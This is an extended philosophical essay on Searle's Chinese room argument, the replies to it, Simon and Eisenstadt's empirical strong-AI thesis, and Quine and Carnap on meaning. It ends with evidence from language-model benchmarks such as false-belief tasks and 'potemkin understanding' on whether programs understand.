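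Stevan Harnad, one of the few contributors to the 2002 volume who side with Searle here, calls the memorising story decisive and the talk of hidden systems ad hoc. But he also writes, in a passage Damper quotes, that such speculations "show only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof". This matters a great deal for a claim that something is impossible. Harnad may be right that nobody would believe in a hidden Chinese speaker without already believing in strong AI, but Searle still has to rule one out, because he claims to have described a case in which the program runs and no understanding results.

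### A second mind in the same head

Supporters of the virtual mind reply suggest that a running program may create a new mind, and that this mind, rather than the man or the whole system of man, rules and paper, would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this mind to a character in a computer game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, though the console itself is neither clever nor stupid. Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

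The reply changes what strong AI says. The thesis that whatever runs the program understands becomes:

∃P □∀x (x runs P → x's running P produces some y that understands)

This claim still covers every possible case, but a man who runs P without understanding is no longer a counterexample, because y need not be the man.

Cole supports the reply by describing the conversation in more detail. Searle was thinking of Schank's programs, which answered questions about other people's meals. A program that could pass an unrestricted test would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not affect them. Cole then imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different beliefs and memories, and each answerer denies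 knowing the other's language. If anyone understands, there seem to be two who do, and they cannot both be the man because their properties are incompatible.

These examples show that if the program produces understanding, the one who understands is probably not the man. They do not show that it produces any, since a novelist can also give two characters incompatible memories without creating two minds. The physicist Roger Penrose finds the idea of a second mind very implausible. He expands the Chinese gym to the size of India and doubts that the people's work could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting the consciousness of any of them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle has done nothing to rule out separate minds in the same physical system. Maudlin's point is enough to defeat a claimed proof that there is no second mind, but Penrose's doubt may still be a good reason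 not to believe in one.

### What running a program adds

David Chalmers's parody of the 1984 argument replaces programs with recipes:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

People make cakes by implementing recipes, so the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. The premises concern a recipe as a text, while the conclusion concerns what happens when somebody follows it. Chalmers thinks that Searle makes the same move from programs as abstract rules to machines that run them. A running computer is a physical system in which voltages cause other voltages, and "0" and "1" are names that people find it convenient to give them. Dennett describes programming as a way of changing how a system's states depend on one another, which he thinks is just the kind of change that could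 give something a mind. (He also thinks it unlikely that anything except an organic brain could in fact run the right programs.)

Searle had an answer in 1980, when he wrote that a formal program has no causal powers except to produce the next step when the machine is running. Any other powers belong to the hardware, so they cannot help the program version. Moreover, the man in Searle's original story is running the program. The parody therefore damages the 1984 argument, which starts from programs in the abstract, much more than it damages the story.

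The cake is also an awkward example for a defender of strong AI. A cake is crumbly partly because of the flour and butter its recipe specifies, and the same steps carried out with modelling clay would not produce a cake. A program does not specify a material, and the corresponding claim about programs requires understanding to appear whatever the material is. By contrast, whether a device works as a thermostat depends on how its states cause one another, not on whether it contains brass or silicon. Searle offers a choice between abstract symbols, which cause nothing, and the physics of a particular machine, but he leaves out the causal organisation that all machines running the program share. If understanding depends on that organisation, as being a thermostat does, running the program could be enough for it.

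In the 1990s Searle tried to rule out this possibility by arguing that computation exists only relative to an observer. He said that, under a suitable interpretation, the moving molecules in a wall match the structure of the word processor WordStar. If people can read any program into any object, running a program is not a physical fact that could explain a mind. Chalmers, Block and Haugeland replied that such a match is not enough. If somebody had pressed a different key on a computer running WordStar, it would have gone into a different state, one specified by the program, whereas a wall does not respond reliably in this way. This reply also weakens Searle's example of the stomach, since there is no reason to think that its states depend on one another as a program for Chinese would require.

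Searle's other "logical truth", that simulation is not duplication, also has exceptions. Searle points out that a simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza. Copeland's counterexample is a computerised engine control that simulates the mechanical control it replaced and in doing so controls the engine. Damper adds that the simulation controls the engine only if we count its sensors and its connections to the engine as part of it. This relates to the robot reply, which holds that a computer needs causal contact with the world before its symbols can mean anything.

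### The argument in modal logic

Modal logic is the logic of possibility and necessity. Damper used it in 2006 to recast the Chinese room as a five-step reductio, an argument that refutes a thesis by deriving something absurd from it. He took the framework from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who had analysed thought experiments in general and called this type a "necessity refuter". Mulder and Muller (2022), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, write it as five statements, which can be filled in for the Chinese room like this:

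- S: Strong AI is true.
- S → □I: If strong AI is true, then necessarily whatever runs program P understands Chinese.
- (I ∧ C) □→ W: If whatever runs P understands Chinese, and a man ran P while the symbols stayed meaningless to him, he would understand Chinese while the symbols were meaningless to him.
- ¬◇W: Nobody could understand Chinese while the symbols were meaningless to him.
- ◇C: A man could run P while the symbols stayed meaningless to him.

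The symbol □→ stands for "if … were so, … would be so". Searle's reader keeps the last four statements and gives up S. Sorensen claimed that five statements of this form are inconsistent, but Mulder and Muller show that they are inconsistent only if a further premise is added. Adding it repairs the schema but does not rescue strong AI, and the correction shows that an argument written in symbols can still lack a premise.

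The replies can be sorted by which of the five statements they challenge, since a critic who wants to keep the original thesis has to reject one of the others, as Feldman explains in *Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*. Supporters of the systems and virtual mind replies deny that strong AI implies anything about the man. Sprevak's objection threatens the claim that a man could run P. Hauser can say that a person might understand Chinese while its symbols seemed meaningless to him, so that the supposed absurdity is only an oddity. Feldman's example is Edmund Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck. Feldman thinks this attack succeeded because the ways of resisting it were so implausible. Searle's critics have better options than Gettier's had, which is probably one reason they have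 not given up.

Shaffer looks for the gap in a different reconstruction of Searle's argument. He lists the facts of the story, including that the man knows no Chinese and that his answers match a native speaker's. Searle then needs the premise that if all these facts could be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer splits this premise into two steps. He accepts that the facts show the man lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states, but finds no argument for the step from there to the claim that syntax is insufficient.

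Shaffer criticizes the usual systems replies almost as strongly. Whether critics say that the man understands or that the room does, they rely only on the symbol manipulation having the same structure as a native speaker's. Whether that is enough for understanding is the question at issue, so these replies also assume their conclusion. Shaffer thinks a defender of strong AI can avoid this fault with a modal reply, which claims only that syntax could be sufficient for understanding, as it is in his imagined world with the extra law of nature.

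Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer has misread the modal scope of a major premise. The scope of "necessarily" is the part of a sentence it governs. "Necessarily, if someone is a bachelor, he is unmarried" is true, but "If someone is a bachelor, he is necessarily unmarried" is false, because he could have married.

Scope certainly matters to "syntax is sufficient for semantics". This can mean that the right syntax always comes with meaning under the laws of some particular world, which is all that Shaffer's extra law provides, or that it does so in every possible world, which is the claim Searle attacks. The usual logic of possibility in the broadest sense, called S5, contains the rule

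◇□p → □p

so that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. If Shaffer meant that syntax might be sufficient in every possible world, he would have to show that it is, and one world with a helpful law cannot show that. His modal reply therefore does not save the program version. His complaint about the step from the man to syntax in general still stands, and it does not depend on the imagined world.

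To refute the program version, Searle needs a possible case in which the right program runs and nothing understands as a result. He has described only a case in which the man in the room does not understand. An opponent can block the refutation just by pointing this out, as Copeland does in what he calls the "logical reply". Without claiming that the room understands Chinese, Copeland argues that the man's failure to understand it does not entail that the room fails to understand it.

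Copeland's "might understand" has to mean that Searle's description leaves open whether running the program produces understanding. If the program really could run without producing understanding, the program version would be false, whatever happened in other cases. To establish the program version, an opponent must go further and show that understanding would arise in every possible case, which none of these replies does.

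### Restricting what counts as running a program

In 1986, Aaron Sloman offered defenders of strong AI a weaker thesis to fall back on. He thought Searle was attacking the thesis that a certain pattern of processes is enough for mental states, however the pattern comes about. He thought most of Searle's opponents were defending a different thesis, on which the processes must also come about through the right causal links.

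The difference matters because of the man's role in the room. In an electronic computer, each state directly causes the next, but in the room the man reads a rule, decides to oby it and writes something down, and he could stop at any moment. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1991 that a system runs a program only if the symbols cause their effects directly, without a person in between. On this account Searle's man is not running the program, so his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. Searle replied that this was "perhaps the most desperate" criticism he had met, and that Fodor gave no argument for it.

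Fodor's restriction does look like an attempt to exclude one inconvenient case. Sloman's division makes it more respectable, because many ordinary concepts require the right kind of cause. A photograph of Turing is a photograph of him because light from his face helped to produce it, and an identical pattern of spilt ink would not be one. The restricted thesis is still a necessity claim:

∃P □∀x (x runs P through the right causal links → x understands)

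Defenders of this reply have to say which links are the right ones without simply listing those that exclude Searle's man. They also give up the thesis that the program alone is sufficient, which Searle set out to refute in 1980.

Another fallback is the claim that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding by running a program, even if understanding Chinese is not among them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the man understands his instructions in English, and Margaret Boden built her "English reply" on this. *Weak Strong AI* extends her reply to the fallback claim. But the man could read English before he entered the room, so his example does not support the claim without a further argument that a computer understands its instructions in the way he does.

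### Did Simon and Eisenstadt concede too much?

Simon and Eisenstadt were right to give up the behavioural version, since Block's lookup table refutes it, but they were too generous in crediting the refutation to Searle. In his story, it is arguably the whole system that passes the test, and he has not shown that the whole system lacks understanding.

If they also meant to concede the program version, they conceded more than Searle had shown. He made it hard to see how a program could guarantee understanding, and his opponents have not described one that does. But his story rules out understanding only in the man, and his premise about syntax is not the logical truth he takes it to be. It is reasonable to conclude that neither side has proved its case on the program version.

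Simon and Eisenstadt could make this concession and keep their empirical thesis, since one machine that understands would be enough for it. But they argued for the thesis by examining how three programs work. If running a program does not guarantee understanding, even a complete description of the program cannot by itself prove that the machine running it understands.

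## What the empirical claim says and how understanding could be tested

Empirical strong AI is the thesis that programmers can produce a machine which "convincingly satisfies ordinary criteria of understanding". Simon and Eisenstadt proposed it as a hypothesis that evidence could settle. The evidence needed depends on how meeting these criteria is related to understanding, which their wording doesn't specify.

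### Doing the tasks and understanding

The performance reading of the thesis is that programs can do the tasks people use to judge understanding, such as translating a letter or answering questions about a story. The mental reading is that some programmed computer literally understands, or could. A program that translated every letter perfectly would be strong evidence for the performance reading, but it would support the mental reading only if translating well requires understanding or is at least good evidence of it.

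The founders of AI often described their field in terms of performance. John McCarthy wanted machines to behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", and Marvin Minsky wanted them to do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that such descriptions avoid the philosophical question of whether deeds that indicate intelligence in a human also indicate it in a machine.

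Searle disputes only the mental reading, because his thought experiment sets no limit on what AI systems can do, as *AI prediction case study 3* points out. But Simon and Eisenstadt meant the mental reading. Simon had long made such claims, and Wikipedia reports an early one, that he and his colleagues had "solved the venerable mind–body problem".

The word "criteria" allows both readings. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated in the 1930s, Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates the difference with angina, then a name for a severe throat infection. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, a patient found to have an inflammation caused by that bacillus has angina by definition. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, because doctors have learned from experience that it usually goes with the bacillus, and a patient can have one without the other. Wittgenstein used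 "criterion" only for the defining sign, but in everyday English the word covers symptoms too.

Suppose that the criteria define understanding. Block mentions two ways of defining intelligence by the Turing test, and the same can be done for understanding:

- Plain definition: x understands = (x takes the test → x passes)
- Carnap's form: x takes the test → (x understands ↔ x passes)

The double arrow means "if and only if". In elementary logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so under the plain definition a stone that nobody ever tests would understand. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised the second form for words like "soluble", to avoid calling a match soluble just because nobody had put it in water. His form applies only to things that somebody tests. On either version, once a machine has passed, it makes no sense to ask whether it also understands,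 and the performance and mental readings are equivalent for that machine.

If the criteria are evidence, the question does make sense. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) sets out the tenets of computationalism. According to Rapaport, one of them is that the strongest empirical test for mental states is whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person in Turing's test. Someone who believes this can still say, without contradiction, that a particular machine passes the test but has no mind.

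Searle relied on this distinction in 1980, when critics asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, if not by their behaviour. He answered that the problem was what he was attributing to other people when he said they had mental states, not how he knew they had them. His critics reply that we would have the same evidence for a robot as for a visitor from another planet, so it would be arbitrary to accept it in only one case. They may be right about the strength of the evidence, but what it is evidence for is a separate question.

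Simon and Eisenstadt gave up logical strong AI, so they can't define "understands" simply as "passes the Turing test". Under that definition, whatever passed would necessarily understand, and logical strong AI would be true. They have to either treat good conversation as evidence of understanding or add something to the definition. They added a condition on what happens inside the machine.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

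Simon presented claims about machine intelligence as empirical long before he answered Searle. In their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), he and Newell proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can combine into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. For example, a robot's internal symbol designates a door if the robot can use the symbol to open the door, or to act differently depending on whether the door is open. In most programs of the time, the designated object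 was another expression in the same memory. A system can interpret an expression that designates a process if it can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a line of its program.

By "general intelligent action" Newell and Simon meant action with the same scope as human action. The system must be able to behave in ways that suit its goals and its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Their hypothesis makes two claims about such action:

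- Necessity: any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
- Sufficiency: any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so as to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis with the cell doctrine in biology, the germ theory of disease and plate tectonics. Each of these is a short, general statement about what some part of nature consists of or how it works. Biologists had to learn by observation that organisms consist of cells, because the meaning of "organism" does not imply it. Similarly, the definition of a symbol system does not mention intelligence, so a connection between the two would be a discovery. They thought of each new program as an experiment whose result people learn by running the program and analysing what it does. They accepted that the hypothesis could be false, and held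 that only empirical evidence could support or undermine it scientifically.

An intelligent creature whose brain worked without symbols would have counted against the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. The claim that a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence would have been weakened if programs had persistently failed to produce some kind of intelligent action, whatever their size or organisation. Such failure could never be conclusive, because the next program might succeed, but decades without progress on some ordinary human task would have made the hypothesis much less credible. In support of the hypothesis, Newell and Simon cited working programs and psychological studies that compared people's problem solving, step by step, with a program's. They also cited the lack of any equally specific rival theory, which was weaker support because a rival could appear later.

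Empirical strong AI requires only that one program that understands can be built, and makes no claim about how all minds work. A neural network that acted intelligently without using symbols in Newell and Simon's sense would undermine their claim that intelligence requires such symbols. It could still support empirical strong AI, because neural networks can run on ordinary computers.

Simon and Eisenstadt's 2002 thesis is also bolder because it is about understanding. The 1976 hypothesis was about appropriate action, which observers can see, so it could be true even if no symbol system ever had a mind. Evidence about action doesn't settle the later thesis without some account of how action and understanding are related.

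### A definition that provides a test

Simon and Eisenstadt held that nobody can settle whether computers understand without "a definition of the term 'understand' that can provide a test". According to Rapaport, the tests they name are translation, answering questions in natural language, and "similar tasks".

Translation is a reasonable test of understanding because good translators often have to know about more than words. In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a child who finds the toy box he was looking for. To translate "pen" into most languages, a translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Answering questions can require the same kind of knowledge. In one of Searle's illustrations, a man in a restaurant receives a burnt hamburger and storms out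 without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it will say that he probably did not, although this is not stated in the story.

Terry Winograd, who wrote a celebrated early language program, doubted that "understand" could be defined this way. In his essay for the 2002 volume, he says that people have clear intuitions that pencil sharpeners do not understand and human beings do, but that a computer is a "mix-and-match" of the two, which our language is not equipped to describe. Rapaport agrees that the word has many senses but thinks this is not a problem once we pick one. A reader understands a newspaper editorial in one sense if she can answer ordinary comprehension questions about it, and in another if she catches its political undertones. For each sense, we can ask whether a computer also understands, as long as we judge it by the same criteria.

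Roger Schank's work shows why it matters which sense of "understand" we pick. In 1978 he explained that by saying his program SAM understood a story, he meant that it could create a linked chain of causes and effects representing what had happened. By that definition SAM may well have understood, and anyone could check by examining the chain. But SAM could link "ordered a hamburger" to "ate a hamburger" correctly without having any idea what a hamburger was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle's argument concerns our ordinary competence with such words, not a technical sense of "understand". By 2015 Schank himself said that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". Simon and Eisenstadt promised to meet the ordinary criteria, so they cannot rely on a technical definition like Schank's from 1978.

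A test also needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, a paper on the further development of ELIZA, Weizenbaum (1967) argues that this depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines can understand absolutely. A tourist who asks the way to the station needs less understanding from a listener than a patient who describes a pain. Damper similarly criticises Searle for treating understanding in the Chinese room as all-or-nothing, and repeats the psychologist Robert Abelson's question about when a person goes from merely manipulating rules to really understanding. If there is no sharp line for people, any definition that draws one for machines will be partly a matter of choice.

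Whether a program counts as understanding can depend on the standard used. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books on a Japanese computer project, little remained to be done by the standards Simon and Newell had evidently held twenty-five years earlier. The essay contrasted those standards with another way of interpreting words such as "judgment" and "understanding".

Simon and Eisenstadt's demand is also too strong for most sciences to meet. Goldsmiths could tell gold from pyrites by its weight and its reaction to acids long before chemists could say what gold was. They needed agreed samples and tests that sorted them correctly, and they could improve the tests as they learned more. People could study understanding in machines the same way, starting from clear cases. Defining understanding in advance makes it easier to tell when the hypothesis has succeeded, but critics could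 then object that the word had been redefined to fit the machine.

### Quine's rabbit

A critic may say that if a test can always give the wrong answer, no test will ever establish that a machine understands. Simon and Eisenstadt replied that the same problem applies to people. They cited *Word and Object* (1960), by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, as showing that some empirical uncertainty always remains when we attribute understanding to human beings.

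Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" on many occasions. People agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is.

But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might mean any of these. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but then she has to know which local word means "same". If she translates that word as "belongs with" instead, the answers will fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concludes that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible.

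Quine's argument supports Simon and Eisenstadt less directly than they suggest. His linguist never doubts that the speakers understand their own language, and has difficulty only in saying what their words mean. Quine also denied that there is a fact about what the words mean, whereas someone who is uncertain normally assumes that there is a fact and lacks the evidence for it. The older problem of how we know that other people have minds would have supported their case better.

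The argument was also unlikely to persuade Searle, who had rejected it in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). Searle said he knew that by "rabbit" he meant a rabbit and not a rabbit part. He thought that a theory based on behaviour left something out if it could not distinguish the two. But Searle has this knowledge only about himself. He needs evidence, like anyone else, to judge that his neighbour understands English, and Simon and Eisenstadt can reasonably ask him not to demand certainty about machines that he lacks about his neighbour.

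### Carnap's horse and Carnap's robot

Simon and Eisenstadt took the inner part of their standard from Carnap. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. Two words can have the same extension but different intensions. "Unicorn" and "goblin" both apply to nothing, but a person looking for a unicorn would not be satisfied with a goblin.

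In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), Carnap discusses how a linguist could discover the intensions of words used by a German speaker named Karl. Suppose two linguists show Karl animals, note which ones he calls "Pferd", and agree on the word's extension, the set of all horses. One writes in her dictionary that "Pferd" means "horse". The other writes that it means "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no animal they could show Karl would prove either of them wrong.

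Carnap solves this by asking about possible cases as well as actual ones. The linguists can describe or draw a horse with a single horn on its forehead and ask Karl whether he would call it a "Pferd". If he says no, the second dictionary is wrong. Carnap therefore regards a statement about intensions as an ordinary empirical hypothesis that observers can test by what a speaker says.

Carnap then replaces Karl with a robot that can examine objects and accept or reject words for them. A linguist can question the robot as she questioned Karl. But if she knows how it was built, she can also infer how it would respond to any object, including objects nobody will ever show it. He thought this method more powerful where it is available, because questions test one case at a time, while the robot's structure can reveal the general condition under which it accepts a word. If the robot's circuits check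 for hooves, a mane and a certain shape of head but never for a horn, the linguist can tell without drawing a unicorn that the robot would accept one.

This is probably the best support for Simon and Eisenstadt's claim that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person. The linguist has to infer the condition from a limited number of Karl's answers, but she may be able to find it directly in the robot's design.

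It is difficult to rely on both Quine and Carnap, however. Carnap was answering doubts that Quine had already raised about whether intensions were fit for scientific use. *Philosophy and the Vision of Language* describes how Quine gradually moved away from the programme of Carnap, his mentor, and towards radical translation, his name for the linguist's task. If Quine's argument is sound, it also casts doubt on whether inspecting the robot can reveal what its symbols mean. A circuit that responds whenever a rabbit is in view also responds whenever an attached rabbit part is in view, and the wiring diagram may not show which of the two its symbol means. Simon and Eisenstadt can use Quine to argue that nobody can be certain about people's intensions, but they cannot accept everything he says and also claim to see a machine's intensions in its program.

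### Right behaviour and the right process

Simon and Eisenstadt's standard therefore requires a machine to behave as someone who understands would in tasks such as translating and answering questions. It must also produce this behaviour by processes that use intensions, so that something in the machine determines what its words apply to.

Each part excludes cases that the other would allow. Block's lookup table could give perfect answers about horses for an hour, but it fails the second part because it contains no condition that would distinguish a horse from a cow. A photocell wired to a loudspeaker that says "light" in bright rooms contains such a condition for one word, but it fails the first part because it cannot translate the word, answer a question about it or use it in a sentence.

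The standard is easiest to apply to words such as "horse" and "hamburger", which people learn to use for things they can see. Its requirements are less clear for "although" or "justice", or for "provable", which applies to formulas. In their 1998 paper on Gödel's theorem, Simon and Eisenstadt argued that even a reader of a formal proof needs a suitable semantics, so they did not think that meaning was confined to visible things. But showing a machine objects cannot test whether it understands such words, and a machine might understand "horse" but not "justice".

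The two-part standard also does not remove the ambiguity between the performance and mental readings. Carnap defined a word's intension only by the conditions under which a speaker is willing to apply the word. This does not require the speaker to be conscious of anything, which is why he could extend the notion to a robot. If understanding consists in meeting the two-part standard, a machine that meets it understands. If the standard is only very good evidence of understanding, Searle can accept that a machine meets it and still ask whether the machine understands. His objection would be weaker than before, because he could no longer complain that his opponents had looked only at outputs.

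### Clever Hans

Simon and Eisenstadt compared the Chinese room to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a hoof and could apparently add, work with fractions and give the date. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of deliberate trickery.

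Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. In some trials von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so neither knew the sum. Hans, who was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, was now usually wrong. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst watched the questioners and found that they were cueing Hans without knowing it. They leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped.

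Pfungst later played the part of the horse in the laboratory. People thought of a number, and he tapped until he saw the small movement of the head. He often gave the right number without being told it.

Simon and Eisenstadt thought the man in Searle's room was performing the same kind of trick, and that watching him closely would expose him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes them for not explaining how anyone would do this or how it would affect the argument.

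Their own standard suggests an answer to the first complaint. An observer inside the room would see the man match characters with shapes in a book and never use a character to pick out anything it stands for. If the observer took the book away, the man could no longer reply in Chinese. If the man had memorised the book, the observer could put a hamburger and a shoe in front of him and ask him in written Chinese to hand over the hamburger. He could only guess, because his rules specify which characters to write back but do not connect any character with either object. In Carnap's terms, the man has no intension for the Chinese word. This test goes beyond written conversation, so it suits people who have already conceded that written conversation does not guarantee understanding.

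The man in the room is only partly like the horse Hans. Hans got his answers from the questioner, so he failed when the questioner did not know them. The man gets his from the rules, so he could correctly answer a question even if nobody outside knew the answer. Watching him would show that he is not the source of the answers, but supporters of the systems reply would point out that this doesn't show that the whole system of man and rules lacks understanding.

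Searle would be happy to see the man exposed, since he says himself that the man understands nothing. Exposing the man helps Simon and Eisenstadt only if some programmed computer would pass the same inspection. Such a computer would have processes that connect its words with what they apply to, which the man lacks. Searle could then no longer argue from the man's ignorance to the computer's without explaining why that difference does not matter. A program without such processes would fail the inspection just as the man does, however good its answers were.

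## What programs can do on tests of understanding

SAM, Roger Schank's story program from the 1970s, answered questions by filling in what the stories left out. Suppose a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, left a large tip and went home. SAM would translate each sentence into a notation for basic actions and match these actions against its restaurant script. In the script, the customer eats what he ordered and pays for it, so SAM would add these events to its record of the story. It could then answer "What did John eat?" with "lobster", although no sentence in the story mentions eating.

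When Schank said in 1978 that SAM understood a story, he meant that it built such a record. But SAM could fill the gaps only in stories for which somebody had written a script, and restaurants suited it well because a meal out follows much the same course every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus was an earlier critic of such methods, arguing from 1965 onwards that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life. He stressed the background that people rely on without putting it into words.

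Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not need hand-written scripts. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, find it surprising that such simple training produces systems that can handle a vast range of tasks, since developers had usually trained earlier systems for one task each. A language model can answer questions about John's lobster, a visit to the dentist or a divorce. Researchers can measure how well it does so without first deciding whether it has a mind.

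### Reading and translation

The standard tests of reading resemble school comprehension exercises. In SQuAD, a test from 2016, a program reads a passage and answers questions about it. GLUE, from 2018, is a collection of nine language tasks. Google's BERT, an early predecessor of today's models, soon brought scores on both close to 100%, according to Keller and Eisenmann. Researchers responded with harder tests, including SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE and CoQA, and newer models quickly reached the top of those too.

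SuperGLUE's eight tasks cover skills such as reading comprehension, causal reasoning and working out which sense of a word is meant in a sentence. *Beyond rating scales* counts twenty models that had surpassed human performance on standardized language tests by September 2022. The human baseline for such tests comes from non-experts, so the models matched the answer key more often than ordinary test-takers did. This does not show that they read as well as a careful person with plenty of time.

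Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. Keller and Eisenmann write that most current language models can handle several languages to some degree, but that for machine translation developers still prefer a different design that excels at mapping one sequence of words onto another. The best translation program may therefore be a poor choice for conversation.

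Translation may also be weaker evidence of understanding than Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen suggests. A program trained on enough text might choose "playpen" just because the story also contains "child" and "toy". A tester could check this by keeping the child and the toys in the story but changing the sentence to "The ink was in the pen". A program that relied on the nearby words would still choose "playpen", whereas one that used facts about pens would not.

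### Questions the model may have seen

Altering a question in this way also guards against the more basic problem that a model may have been trained on the original. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where many published tests are available, often with the answers.

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a task that psychologists introduced in 1983 to test this ability, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who understands that the person has a false belief will choose the original place.

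Keller and Eisenmann review studies that gave such tasks to language models. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than people on tests of irony and other non-literal language. Critics answered that GPT-4's training data probably included the tasks. Chen and colleagues then wrote new tasks from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on each one. Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Memorised answers may have inflated GPT-4's scores in the first study, but they cannot explain its success on the new tasks.

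Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief tasks. In one familiar version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, often still predicted that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate.

Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors that look like memorized answers have another explanation. When they spelled out what the change implied, for instance that a person can see what is in a transparent bag, the models got many more of the altered tasks right. The models could apparently keep track of a belief but did not work out that people can see into a transparent bag. That is still a failure by ordinary standards, since adult readers don't need transparency explained to them. But the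 models tested were GPT-3.5 and others of its time, and later models may not fail in this way.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands "haiku" by asking for a definition and a few examples. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will repeatedly make the same mistake, so a few questions can reveal it. A model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, and the same questions could fail to detect this.

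They state this formally. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest set of strings that no person would label correctly throughout without having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Russian legend, when

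f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

The model answers every question in the keystone correctly but still misunderstands the concept. Tests designed for people are reliable for models only if models' misunderstandings are ones that people also have.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, first defined each concept. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples to be classified, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum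 for signs of bias.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their average failure rates at using it, which the researchers call potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it did not.

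The classification rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Guessing would be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, and they are high for a system that has just given a correct definition. The models also differed a good deal. When they had to generate examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

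A second experiment tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 had failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still apply a concept badly.

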